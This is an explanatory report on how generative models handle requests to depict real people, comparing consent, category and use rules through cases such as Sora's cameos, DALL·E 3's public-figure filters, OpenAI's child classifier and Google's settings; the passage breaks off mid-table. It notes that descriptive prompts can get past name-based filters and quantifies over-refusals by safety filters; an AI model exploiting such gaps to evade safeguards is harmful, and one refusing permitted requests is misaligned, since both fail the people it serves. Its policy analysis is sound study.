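# How generative models should treat requests involving real people's likenesses, living or dead

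## What counts as a likeness request

A likeness is any rendering from which people can recognise a particular real person. They usually recognise the face, but a body, a voice or a manner of speaking can be enough. Generative models, the AI systems that produce pictures, video, speech and text on request, can now make a likeness of almost anyone, living or dead, so the companies that build them have to decide which likeness requests to fulfil. They can ask whether the person agreed, or apply different rules to some people, such as children or celebrities. Or they can allow depiction in general and forbid particular harmful uses.

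### Recognition in pictures, sound and text

Courts have argued for more than a century about what makes a person recognizable, and have found no single feature that decides it. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) traced the case law back to an 1858 French ruling on drawings of an actress on her deathbed, and concluded that a consensus of viewers makes something a likeness. In one case they discuss, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face does not show. The court left it to the jury to decide whether viewers could identify the plaintiff.

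Legal definitions often add a second condition, realism. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) uses "digital replica" and "deepfake" interchangeably for a video, image or audio recording that realistically but falsely depicts someone. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that is not law, likewise covers only "highly realistic" renderings of a voice or a visual likeness. So a pencil caricature of a president is a likeness but not a digital replica, and a written imitation of the president falls outside both definitions.

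A voice alone can be a likeness. In April 2023, a song performed by AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices passed fifteen million views online, and neither singer knew about it until it came out. The same kind of tool has welcome uses. The Copyright Office also describes how the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke, used AI to release his first song in over a decade.

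Text differs from other media because the name is usually what identifies the person. A user may ask for an invented quotation from a real person, or for role-play in which a chatbot answers as that person. The role-play user knows the words are invented, but someone who later sees the quotation on its own may not. A model can also imitate a person's writing closely enough that acquaintances would take it for theirs. *Who are you?* (2026) describes what this requires in live chat: measurable habits of style, personality traits, facts about the person's life, and a searchable archive of old messages. The lead author built the system to impersonate himself, using his own archive, so it is little evidence of how easily a stranger could impersonate someone else. Public figures are more exposed, as *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) points out, because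 a model can learn their style from the large amount of their text that is publicly available.

Some related requests don't count as likeness requests. An essay about a senator is not a likeness of the senator, and a landscape in a living painter's style does not depict the painter.

### Naming, describing and uploading

A real person can get into a picture by three routes, and the routes expose different people.

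A name alone produces a person's likeness only if the training data held enough labelled pictures of that person. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available image models the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, along with made-up near-copies of those names. The name "Jodie Foster" produced the actor's face, while "Jolie Fuster" produced a plausible stranger. Generated faces tended to be closer to the real ones for people whose entries had more page views, though the correlation was moderate (0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). For the least famous tenth, a classifier given the generated faces could hardly distinguish real names from invented ones. Even these people had Wikipedia entries, so a name alone should produce an invented face for most private individuals. Newer models than those tested may well have learned more faces.

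A user can also get a real person's likeness by describing them without giving their name. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen image models in March 2026 on celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of prompts that used the name, and most of the prompts they let through were for logos. When the prompts gave only a description, the fourteen models on average refused 7–8% and produced something recognisable in 27–28% of cases. The 27–28% figure is an upper guide for faces, because celebrities came out recognisable far less often than any other category. It is also rough, because the judgement was made by an automated detector that had been right only 68% of the time on a separate set of test images. Even so, a filter that looks for names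 will miss some requests for famous people, as well as cases where a user who wanted no one in particular gets a known face.

A model can depict someone who isn't famous if the user uploads a picture, because the face is already there and the model only has to change what surrounds it. Bariach and colleagues call a model "indexically sufficient" for a person if it can produce that person's likeness from its training data alone, which isn't necessary with an upload. Users of open models have an option in between. They can train a small add-on on a handful of someone's photographs, after which the person's name in a prompt is enough to produce their likeness, as it would be for a film star. Developers have written different rules for uploads and text prompts. In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, required explicit consent from any real person whose picture a user edited, but let users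 generate many public figures from a text prompt unless the figure had objected, according to its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025).

### Who is involved, and what they have at stake

The requester types the prompt or uploads the file. The person depicted is usually absent and often never learns of the request. If the requester shares the result, viewers often see it without the prompt that would explain it. A dead person may have a family and an estate, meaning the heirs or company that hold the person's legal rights. Family members sometimes hold these rights themselves and are sometimes estranged from those who do. The developer is the only party besides the requester who is present when the model makes the picture.

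Some harm comes from making a likeness, and some only from spreading it. A fake photograph of a politician does little harm while it stays on the requester's computer. Bariach and colleagues attribute most harms to spreading, when a social media platform can still intervene, but they count sexual images of a real person, and above all sexual images of children, as harmful from the moment they exist. Only the developer, or someone further upstream, can prevent that harm.

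Six interests recur in the disputes:

- Privacy is the interest in keeping one's face and body out of strangers' hands, and a sexual image can violate it even if nobody but its maker sees it.
- Dignity is the interest in not becoming someone else's puppet or object of ridicule, whether or not anyone believes the picture.
- Income is at stake mainly for performers, some of whom, including voice actors, have already lost work to AI copies.
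- Reputation suffers when people believe, or half believe, that someone did what a picture shows.
- Viewers have an interest in not being deceived, as did the finance worker who sent $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video call with replicas of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues.
- Free expression covers the satirist, the biographer and the teacher who want to depict people without asking them, and their audiences too.

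Proposals for stronger protection meet the most resistance over free expression. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) opposed the NO FAKES bill as another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms. The record of abuse supports stronger protection. The Copyright Office cited a 2023 count in which explicit material made up 98% of deepfake videos online, and women 99% of the people in them. Because that count covers posted deepfakes, it doesn't measure how many of the likeness requests made to mainstream image models today are abusive. Most of those requests may be harmless.

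### What the law already protects

The right of publicity, mostly a matter of US state law, protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, face, voice or other identifying features, according to the law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (September 2026). Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, which can include photographs and voice recordings. Defamation law protects reputation against false statements of fact. Digital-replica laws protect people against realistic computer-made copies of their voice or appearance.

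The last group is new and patchy. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, counted eight US states with such statutes in August 2026. Some mainly cover performers, celebrities or the dead, while others cover identifiable people more broadly. On 30 September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a federal bill that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

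A developer's policy may be stricter than any of this. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using anyone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", whether or not the user makes money from it or lives in a state with a digital-replica law. A developer can also act earlier than the law would, by having its model decline to make a replica, whereas the Copyright Office wanted liability to begin when someone distributes one. Users may still be sued over a picture that a model produces within the developer's rules, and OpenAI warns them that its rules do not replace legal requirements.

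### Three policies and two errors

A consent rule permits a likeness only if the person depicted, or someone entitled to act for them, has agreed to that use. The model cannot check for this agreement because it happens outside the conversation. Developers have therefore relied on attestation, a user's unverified statement that the people in an uploaded picture agree. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reported that in March 2026 OpenAI's video generator Sora accepted uploaded pictures of people on that basis.

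A category rule depends on the kind of person depicted: famous or not, female or male, under 18 or adult. To apply it, the system has to identify the person in the picture, or at least guess their age or sex from their face.

A use rule allows depiction by default and forbids particular uses, such as deception, sexual imagery or harassment. The system needs to judge both what the picture shows and how the requester will use it, but the prompt may reveal only what the picture shows.

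Real policies mix these rules. OpenAI's current wording requires consent only when a viewer might take the result for real, which combines a consent rule with a use rule. Its 2025 arrangement for public figures was an opt-out, under which users could depict a person until that person objected. Both consent rules and opt-outs take the person's wishes into account, but an opt-out is much weaker because the person has to find out about the depiction and object to it.

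A system can fail to carry out a likeness policy in two ways. A false allow serves a request that the policy forbids, and an over-refusal turns down a request that the policy allows. These errors can be measured as the share of forbidden requests served and the share of allowed requests refused, though the two shares may not matter equally in practice. Suppose that one likeness request in a hundred breaks the rules and that the system errs 5% of the time in each direction. Out of 100,000 requests, it will serve 50 forbidden ones and refuse 4,950 allowed ones. That many refusals would hardly be justified if the forbidden requests were for unflattering cartoons, but far more might be justified if they were for sexual images of schoolchildren.

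Both errors are measured against a written policy, so they don't show whether the policy itself is good. A developer that banned all depictions of real people could score perfectly on both and still have a bad policy. The policy is also needed to turn a refusal rate into an error rate. Hoag and colleagues found that one Amazon model refused about half of all their prompts, but nobody can say how many of those refusals were mistakes without knowing which prompts Amazon meant to allow. Comparing the three policies therefore requires judging separately whether each policy gives the right answer to a request and whether a system can reliably give the answer the policy calls for.

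### Six test requests

The following requests pull the three policies apart. In each, the user says nothing beyond what appears here.

1. A user names a sitting senator and asks for a picture of the senator as a circus clown. Hardly anyone would take it for a real event, and the senator would probably refuse permission.
2. A user uploads a colleague's holiday photo and asks the model to change the clothes to swimwear. The colleague is a private person, the result is not nude, and the user does not mention having asked.
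3. A user uploads an old photograph of their dead grandmother and asks the model to make her smile and turn her head. She cannot consent, and the user may or may not speak for the rest of the family.
4. A user asks for a video of Martin Luther King Jr. giving a speech he never gave. King died in 1968, but his estate and his children are still there to object, and his face and voice are familiar enough for a clip to pass as archive footage.
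5. A user names a famous 15-year-old actor and asks for a film poster with the actor in it. Nothing about the poster is improper. The person is both a celebrity and a child, so a rule that is relaxed about fame and strict about age has to say which comes first.
6. A user asks for Socrates sitting in a café. He has been dead for more than 2,400 years and has no estate. The surviving busts are copies of portraits whose accuracy nobody can check, so viewers would recognise a beard and a snub nose that may never have been his.

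## Consent as the organising rule

Under a consent rule, people decide whether others may use their faces and voices, and the rule applies equally to bus drivers and film stars. Actors have been its most vocal advocates because their income depends on their likeness, but they have asked for a rule that protects everyone.

### The case for asking first

In November 2026 Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox and other British actors wrote to the UK's culture secretary asking for "personality rights", which would let people object to unauthorised AI replicas of themselves. "Lifelike digital replicas can be generated by anyone and made to do anything," they wrote. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that they wanted these rights for politicians and the public as well as performers. The News International's *Why are British actors angry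 over AI companies?* (2026) quotes a demand for rights for "every one of us" from Equity, the performers' union that organised the letter. Equity said more than 5,000 of its members had signed it.

SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, had pressed OpenAI on the same point in October 2025 over its video generator, Sora. The union's president, Sean Astin, called opt-in protocols "the only way to do business" in a joint statement, reproduced in full in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). In MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, objected to opt-outs on the practical ground that rights holders cannot find every use of their material. Under an opt-out rule, a bus driver would have to search without an agent's help.

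The rule also spares developers from judging who counts as a public figure. A developer that treats public figures differently has to decide whether the category includes people who are only a little famous, such as a town councillor, a murder victim's brother or a woman in last week's viral clip. Under a consent rule, it only has to find out whether they agreed.

People also differ in what they find degrading. One actor may enjoy appearing in strangers' jokes and another may hate it, and a consent rule can satisfy both without the developer deciding who is right. Performers can also sell their permission. Chaley Rose, an actor in the television series *Nashville*, told NPR that she would hate to have "my image out there and not have given permission". She also wanted to do the acting herself, or at least control the performance.

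### How Sora's cameos worked

OpenAI built the fullest consumer version of this rule into the Sora app, which it launched on 30 September 2025. It first called the feature cameos and later renamed it characters. Two of the company's safety pages, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), set out how it worked:

1. **Enrolment.** Users let the app capture their own face and voice, which became a character that could appear in generated videos.
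2. **Access.** They decided who else could use the character. By March 2026, blocking an account also stopped its owner from using it.
3. **Limits.** OpenAI applied extra safety filters to any video with a character in it. Users could add preferences, such as always wearing a fedora. A stricter setting, available by March 2026, limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.
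4. **Review.** They could see every video containing their character, including drafts that other people had made and never shared.
5. **Deletion.** They could delete any of those videos, and report the ones that broke the rules.
6. **Revocation.** They could withdraw someone's access at any time.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the launch version blocked videos of real people who had not consented through a cameo, and restricted uploads of photographs showing people. From March 2026, OpenAI accepted an attestation for such photographs, which was a weaker check than a cameo because the person in the photograph didn't have to do anything.

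Sora had an unusual safeguard that showed people other users' drafts of them, so a user couldn't make a humiliating video of a friend and keep it secret from them. But the friend saw the draft only after it was made, which is too late to prevent the harm of a sexual image. For those images OpenAI relied on filters. In its own tests on deliberately hostile prompts, the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used a likeness and let through 97.6% of harmless content in the same category. Error rates would presumably differ for ordinary users. These results measure how well the filters blocked sexual content, regardless of who was in it. The system card has no figure for how often Sora depicted someone who had never enrolled.

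Revoking consent stopped someone from making further videos, but removing existing videos was a separate step. Neither step could remove copies that a user had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

### The Cranston dispute and the end of Sora

The actor Bryan Cranston had not opted in to Sora, but users of the invitation-only launch version generated his voice and likeness. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October 2025 he, the union, OpenAI, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret, attributed the videos to error, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints. Cranston thanked the company and said he hoped that others would respect "our personal and professional right to manage replication of our voice and likeness". The signatories endorsed the NO FAKES Act.

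The system card OpenAI published on launch day required opt-in, and the joint statement says the same. Cranston won better enforcement of this existing rule. MPR News, carrying NPR's story, instead reported that OpenAI had announced an opt-in policy in response to Hollywood's concerns.

A developer can't enforce the consent rule with only a list of users who have agreed. To refuse a video of Cranston, the system has to recognise him, and he has never given it a recording to compare. Blocking his name isn't enough, because a description can also produce a famous face. Text prompts rarely produce a private person's face, so the rule will be hardest to enforce for famous people, even though it applies equally to everyone.

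A famous person also has more help when enforcement fails. Cranston had a union and an agency to take up his complaint, but a private person would probably have had only the app's report button. The dead could not opt in or complain, and OpenAI took down videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate objected.

OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch, and gave no reason in its closing notice. A month earlier, the company had been expanding what users could do with photographs of real people, so the closure doesn't look like a retreat over likeness, though it could have been. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the consent system worked. It does show a limit of keeping permissions inside one product, since a person's choices in Sora never applied to other companies' video models and nobody can use those settings now.

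### Permission with conditions

Consent can come with conditions. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry in which artists state the conditions on which others may use their work, style or likeness. The system would check those conditions each time a user made a request. Anyone missing from the registry would count as having refused. The researchers work for Sony AI, and Sony's music business could profit from paid licences of this kind.

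In the paper's example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. One AI agent identifies the song and the singer. A second agent looks both up in the registry and finds that Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own original material, but has not given permission to use it on someone else's song. The request fails for that reason, and would have failed anyway because the song is not in the registry. The first agent then suggests something Grimes does allow, such as using her voice to sing the user's own song. If the request had passed, the system would have logged it, credited Grimes and made her eligible for payment.

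The same method can handle limits on purpose, channel and period. Suppose a voice actor licenses her voice for narrating school lessons on schools' own websites from 1 January to 31 December 2027. The system should fulfil a request only if it meets all three conditions.

| Request | Purpose | Period | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrate a biology lesson for the school's website, March 2027 | Met | Met | Met | Allow |
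| Narrate the same lesson for TikTok, March 2027 | Met | Met | Not met | Refuse |
| Advertise the school on its website, March 2027 | Not met | Met | Met | Refuse |
| Narrate a biology lesson for the school's website, February 2028 | Met | Not met | Met | Refuse |

The system can check some of these conditions much more reliably than others. It can check the period against the current date. It can infer the purpose from the script, though a script about frogs could be for either a lesson or a textbook advertisement. For the channel, it relies mostly on the teacher's word, and a teacher who promises to use the school's website can still post the recording on TikTok. Hutiri and colleagues want the system to log downloads and distribution, and suggest that platforms may have to enforce artists' terms. That would help someone trace a breach, but the recording would already be out.

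The actor also has to say what happens to old recordings when the licence ends. If the licence period limits only when recordings can be made, the March lesson can stay on the website for years. If it also limits when they can be used, the school has to take the lesson down on 31 December, and someone has to check that it did. Sora's separate controls for revoking access and deleting videos reflected the same distinction.

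Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves several problems unsettled. Nobody has established how accurately a system can verify such conditions, or who should own the registry and run it across countries with different laws. Users may try to trick the system. Well-known artists may collect most of the money, because users ask for them by name. Some artists would refuse any licence because they oppose AI in creative work. The proposal's default refusal gives these artists what they want, provided that the system recognises them.

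### Denmark's bill

Denmark's government wants its copyright law to include a consent requirement that covers everyone. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes two protections in the draft. The first would prohibit publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. The second would protect performers against realistic imitations of their performances. Under the 2025 wording, as translated in Teilmann-Lock's *Copyright extension* (2025), the protection for performers would last for 50 years after the year of their death.

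Sources disagree about whether this is already law in Denmark. Hutiri and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Denmark had changed its copyright law, but they cited a newspaper report from June 2025, when Danish politicians had only agreed to change it. The draft law then did not take effect on either of its planned dates, 31 March and 1 July 2026. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted the same day that parliament still had to approve it.

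Two months later, on 7 December, Olson (2026) called it a law and a "new deepfake regime" in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*. Olson is a partner at Zacco, the firm that sponsored the article. Those words might mean that parliament had voted in the meantime, but a headline is weak evidence of a vote. It is safer to describe the measure as a bill that parliament has not been shown to have passed.

The bill is narrower than the policy OpenAI adopted for Sora. It would require consent for publishing a realistic imitation of an ordinary person, so a model could still make one for private use. Stampe's main aim is to get social media platforms to take unlawful imitations down quickly. France already makes it an offence to share someone's AI-generated image or words without consent, unless it is obvious or stated that they are AI-generated. A labelled fake that is lawful in France could therefore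 be unlawful under the Danish bill.

Denmark's draft would also allow imitation without consent for caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that this exception would leave satirists unsure what is allowed, because Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. The parliament's culture committee raised this concern with the minister in Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29* (2025).

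Somebody turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found it invasive even if it was labelled as satire. She still wants satire to remain legal, but concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. An image model has to respond to a request in seconds, without the months a court can spend on a case like hers.

### Objections and replies

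Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin argued in 2025 that a person who consents once to the use of their data cannot foresee everything a model may later produce from it. Detailed conditions narrow the problem, but a licence for "friendly jokes" doesn't settle whether a particular joke is friendly. Sora addressed this by letting people inspect the results and change their minds. That may suit someone with twenty friends on the app, but a streamer whose character appears in 1,000 ten-second videos a day would need nearly three hours a day to watch them. People who license their likeness widely would have to either approve types of use and accept some unwelcome surprises, or approve each video before its release and license far fewer.

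**Group pictures** require consent from more people. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all five members of a family will agree about 59% of the time, and all twenty pupils in a class photograph about 12% of the time. The family's real chances are probably better, because relatives tend to answer alike. A developer could soften the rule by editing only the people who have agreed. This works for a change to one person, such as a new hat, but not for an edit that involves everyone, such as making the whole class dance. Sora let anyone in a video delete it, even if the other participants wanted to keep it. That seems right for an embarrassing video but harsh for a wedding film that one cousin dislikes. Hutiri and colleagues expect similar conflicts among the rights holders of a song, and have no settled way to resolve them.

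Some people consent because they feel unable to refuse. A studio can tell a little-known actor that the part comes with a digital scan, and the signature is then weak evidence that the actor wanted to be scanned. In December 2025 Equity asked film and television workers to vote on whether they would refuse scanning on set to win AI protections in union agreements, according to Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses*. A union can hold out for terms that one actor could not get, such as a time limit or a fee for each use. Collective bargaining can help unionised performers, but a teenager whose friends all want access to her Sora character has no union. A consent rule works better for her if the default is no access and she can refuse quietly and withdraw consent later.

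**A veto over criticism** is a more serious problem, because the rule can give the wrong answer even when everyone follows it. The senator in the clown picture would refuse consent, and a strict consent rule would make that refusal final. The British actors want their proposed rights to cover politicians, who have the most to gain from suppressing unflattering pictures. Supporters can answer that the rule should apply only to realistic replicas, which would leave cartoonists alone, but that narrower rule would still block a photorealistic clown picture that nobody could mistake for a real event. Denmark's drafters went further and exempted satire itself. The exemption gives up part of the rule's main attraction, because someone now has to judge whether a video is satire and whether it is dangerous misinformation.

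Sora had no such exemption. OpenAI blocked public figures who had not enrolled, whatever the video was about, so a senator could stay out of all political satire made with the app by not enrolling. That may be tolerable in one entertainment app when people have other ways to mock a senator. If every major image and video generator adopted the same rule, politicians would have much more control over how the public could depict them.

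Other people cannot give consent at all. A parent can agree on behalf of the 15-year-old actor in the film poster, but may also be negotiating the fee. An adult who enrolled while healthy and later developed dementia can no longer review drafts or revoke access, so the safeguards stop working when that person most needs them. OpenAI did not rely on consent alone to protect children, so Sora's consent rule included a category rule for age. When its classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload or a cameo, OpenAI applied tighter limits to whatever the user made next.

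A consent rule for the dead has to specify who can consent on their behalf. A user who asks to see their late grandmother smile may be her closest living relative or one of eleven grandchildren, and the system cannot tell which. Requiring all the grandchildren to agree would block most such requests, while accepting the consent of any one of them would mean relying on the user's word. A registry that treats everyone not listed as having refused would permanently forbid a picture of Socrates in a café, because nobody alive has the authority to add him.

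## Rules based on fame, age or gender

A category rule gives everyone in a group the same protection, whether or not they have heard of the product. Developers can apply it without a registry of permissions, and users can't bypass it by claiming that a colleague consented. Developers can also set the strictest limits where harm is concentrated. Fraudsters use famous faces because strangers recognise and trust them, sexual images do children severe harm, and women appear in nearly all explicit deepfakes posted online.

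But the group is only a rough guide to whether a request is harmful, since most pictures of celebrities, children and women are harmless.

### Fame as a reason to refuse

When OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 3 in October 2023, it tried to block images of all public figures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) cited misinformation and ethical questions about consent and misrepresentation as reasons. In an early trial of more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images had shown public figures. Some of those images came from prompts that named no one. For example, "a famous pop-star" could produce a real singer's face.

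OpenAI tried to block images of famous people in several ways. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the image model, could refuse them, and a blocklist caught particular names. ChatGPT also removed names from prompts. A request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became a request for "a political leader" doing so, and LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player". A classifier then checked the finished picture for famous faces.

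OpenAI's barriers cut the share of images showing a public figure from 2.5% in the early version to zero on 500 computer-written prompts that asked for one. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from the trial that seemed especially likely to produce famous faces, and about 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these prompts, the image system stopped another 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without a public figure.

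These tests counted every image without the requested celebrity as a success, even when the request was for Kim with his ukulele, which would have deceived nobody. A ban on depicting public figures also blocks an image of a senator dressed as a clown. It does not stop a user from editing a colleague's holiday photo to put her in swimwear, though she has far fewer ways to respond than a senator does.

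### Fame as a reason to allow

In March 2025 OpenAI began letting users depict adult public figures who had not opted out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) justified the change by citing the value of educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

Some arguments support going further and giving famous people less protection than everyone else. Voters have a legitimate interest in how a senator behaves, but not in how the senator's neighbour behaves. A senator can also call a press conference to deny a fake, and reporters will probably check the denial. American defamation law similarly requires public figures to prove more than private people do to win a case.

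This argument is strongest for people with power. A singer or a goalkeeper also has a press office, but holds no public power that voters need to scrutinise, and may earn a living from the likeness that the rule would let others use. The argument is weakest for people who became famous by accident, such as the survivor of a kidnapping. Fame also makes a fake more dangerous, because a false video of a president can mislead millions of people, far more than the same video of an unknown man would. Fame is therefore a reason both to allow mockery and to worry about deception, and a rule based only on whether someone is famous can't properly account for both.

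### Who counts as famous

A developer can identify famous people by using a list, relying on what its model learned in training, or having a safety monitor judge each case. All three methods are less reliable for people who are famous only locally or briefly.

A town of 20,000 might have a councillor whose face residents know and whose planning decisions they have good reason to mock. No developer will have her on its list of public figures, and the model probably can't draw her from her name. If the rules are looser for public figures, the system will wrongly deny her critics the freedom it gives a senator's critics.

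If thirty million people watch a clip of a man shouting at a waiter, he is briefly easier to recognise than most senators, though he never sought attention. A list of famous people updated every few months will miss him while people are making fakes of him and, once it adds him, may keep him long after most people have forgotten him.

A ban on depicting celebrities may not protect a Finnish quiz show host whom almost every adult in Finland recognises, because the staff in California who write the list of celebrities may not know him. He would then lack the protection that a less recognisable American actor gets, even though a fraudulent advertisement with his face would work very well in Finland.

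When it is unclear whether someone counts as famous, as with the man in the viral clip, listing him as famous protects him if the rule bans depictions of famous people, but exposes him to more ridicule if the rule sets looser limits for them.

Longer lists also produce more false matches. Suppose a face-matching system wrongly links an invented face to a given celebrity once in a million comparisons. With 10,000 celebrities on the list, it will wrongly block about 1% of invented faces. Expanding the list to a million names by adding less famous people, such as local councillors and quiz-show hosts, would raise that to about 63%, if the errors are independent. The developer could require closer matches, but the system would then miss more real celebrities.

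Users of Flow, Google's video tool, report errors of this kind in *Critical Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum. They say its filter for "prominent people" blocks characters they invented and even avatars of themselves. One user's avatar had worked for some time before the filter began to reject it. People with working videos had little reason to post, so the thread can't show how common the errors are. One contributor suspected that Google's own image model tends to give invented characters famous-looking faces, which would fit what OpenAI saw in its DALL·E 3 trial.

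### Google's current rules for celebrities

Google's rules on celebrities vary by product. In 2024 its Gemini app did not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, according to HotHardware's *Google Lifts Ban On Gemini AI Generating Images Of People*. Its current interface for software developers has a "prominent people" setting that allows celebrities by default, though developers can choose to block them, according to Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known*. Allowing celebrities in this setting doesn't guarantee a picture, because Google Cloud also lists filters that detect photorealistic celebrities in prompts and outputs.

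At least one developer met a stricter rule for video. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost described a service that would make short videos of a celebrity artist, and reported having a signed licence for AI video from the artist and the artist's agency. Google's system rejected the reference photograph before generation began because it showed a prominent individual. Xerost asked whether any review process could take the licence into account, and a reply on the forum suggested contacting a sales representative. If the account is accurate, the rule blocked a use that the artist had approved, even though it was presumably meant to protect the artist.

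Google does use a consent rule in its Vids video editor, which restricts personal avatars to the account holder's own likeness. An artist could make an avatar under that rule but could not license it to a company with a separate account.

Advertising has the firmest rule. In November 2026, Google Ads clarified that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures, even if they disclose the use of AI (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*). The rule depends on both who is depicted and how the likeness is used. Google knows that an advertisement is meant to sell something, and a small label may not undo the effect of a trusted face recommending an investment. An image model that receives a request for the same face has much less information about the image's purpose.

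### Why age needs its own rule

Consent can't replace an age rule, because some images of children, including all sexual ones, are unacceptable whoever agrees to them. Even for harmless images, a parent's permission is an imperfect substitute for the child's. A six-year-old whose parents put her in hundreds of comic videos may object when she turns eighteen, by which time other people have copies.

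Age is also easier to define than fame. Everyone is either under 18 or not, and a town councillor's age, unlike their fame, does not depend on which country the user lives in. However, a photograph shows only how old someone looks, which may be several years off their actual age.

For its March 2025 image generator, OpenAI adapted its Sora classifier to give each uploaded image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. The classifier was supposed to apply the child label to any picture containing both an adult and a child. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploads labelled as showing a child. Users could still generate invented, photorealistic children from text, subject to the other safety rules, but OpenAI sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. These rules would have barred a realistic film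 poster of a famous 15-year-old actor, because the age rule took priority over the looser rule for fame.

The ban on edits was broad. A father could not remove a rubbish bin from the background of a family beach photo, and a woman of fifty could not repair a scratched picture of herself at seven, even though she could consent.

### How often the classifier was wrong

OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images, of which 1,113 showed photorealistic children and 919 showed photorealistic adults. Its recall for children, meaning the share of them that it caught, was 0.97. Its precision, meaning the share of its "child" labels that were correct, was 0.80. These figures imply the following counts:

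- **Children caught:** 0.97 × 1,113, or about 1,080.
- **Children missed:** about 33.
- **All images labelled "child":** 1,080 ÷ 0.80, or about 1,350.
- **Other images wrongly labelled "child":** about 270.

Recall for adults was only 0.776, so the classifier labelled about 713 adults correctly and 206 incorrectly. It recognised 99% of the photorealistic people as people, so it can have missed at most about 20 of those 206 adults. It must have labelled the rest, at least 185 or so, as children, which is about a fifth of all the adults in the test. The remaining wrong "child" labels went to pictures without a photorealistic person, such as drawings.

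OpenAI had chosen this balance deliberately, tuning the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. It warned that younger-looking adults might suffer for it.

Precision depends on how many children there are to find. In the test, children outnumbered adults, which is unlikely to be true of ordinary uploads. If *s* is the share of children among photographs of people, and the classifier catches 97% of children and wrongly flags 20% of adults, then:

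precision = 0.97*s* ÷ (0.97*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to 10,000 photographs of people. The shares in the first column are assumptions, since OpenAI did not publish the real share.

| Assumed share of children | Children caught | Children missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 150 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 20% | 1,940 | 60 | 1,600 | 55% |
| 5% | 485 | 15 | 1,900 | 20% |
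| 1% | 97 | 3 | 1,980 | 5% |

If one photograph in twenty showed a child, four out of five people the classifier flagged as children would be adults. The real share may have been lower, because OpenAI may have picked unusually difficult test images.

Refusing 1,900 adults to stop 485 users from editing pictures of children is hard to justify if the edits remove rubbish bins, but much more reasonable if they put the people in underwear. A developer could therefore require strong evidence that someone is an adult before allowing a revealing edit, and apply a much looser test to background changes.

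OpenAI has published less about age detection in its newer image models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports multiple sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories around minors, but gives no recall or precision for a child classifier. It does report that, for one of the two models, 0.52% of sexual requests designed to defeat the safeguards produced an unsafe image that reached the user, compared with 2.07% for the previous generation. OpenAI did not break these results down by the age of the person depicted, so they can't show whether the age check improved.

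### Age settings for developers

Some age rules are settings that a software company chooses when it builds a product on someone else's model. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* offers three explicit choices: people of all ages, adults only, or no people. If the company chooses none, the result depends on the model. The age setting takes precedence over the separate setting for celebrities. Before any other filter applies, the two settings together would treat three simple requests as follows.

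| Age setting | Celebrity setting | A sitting senator | A famous 15-year-old | An invented child |
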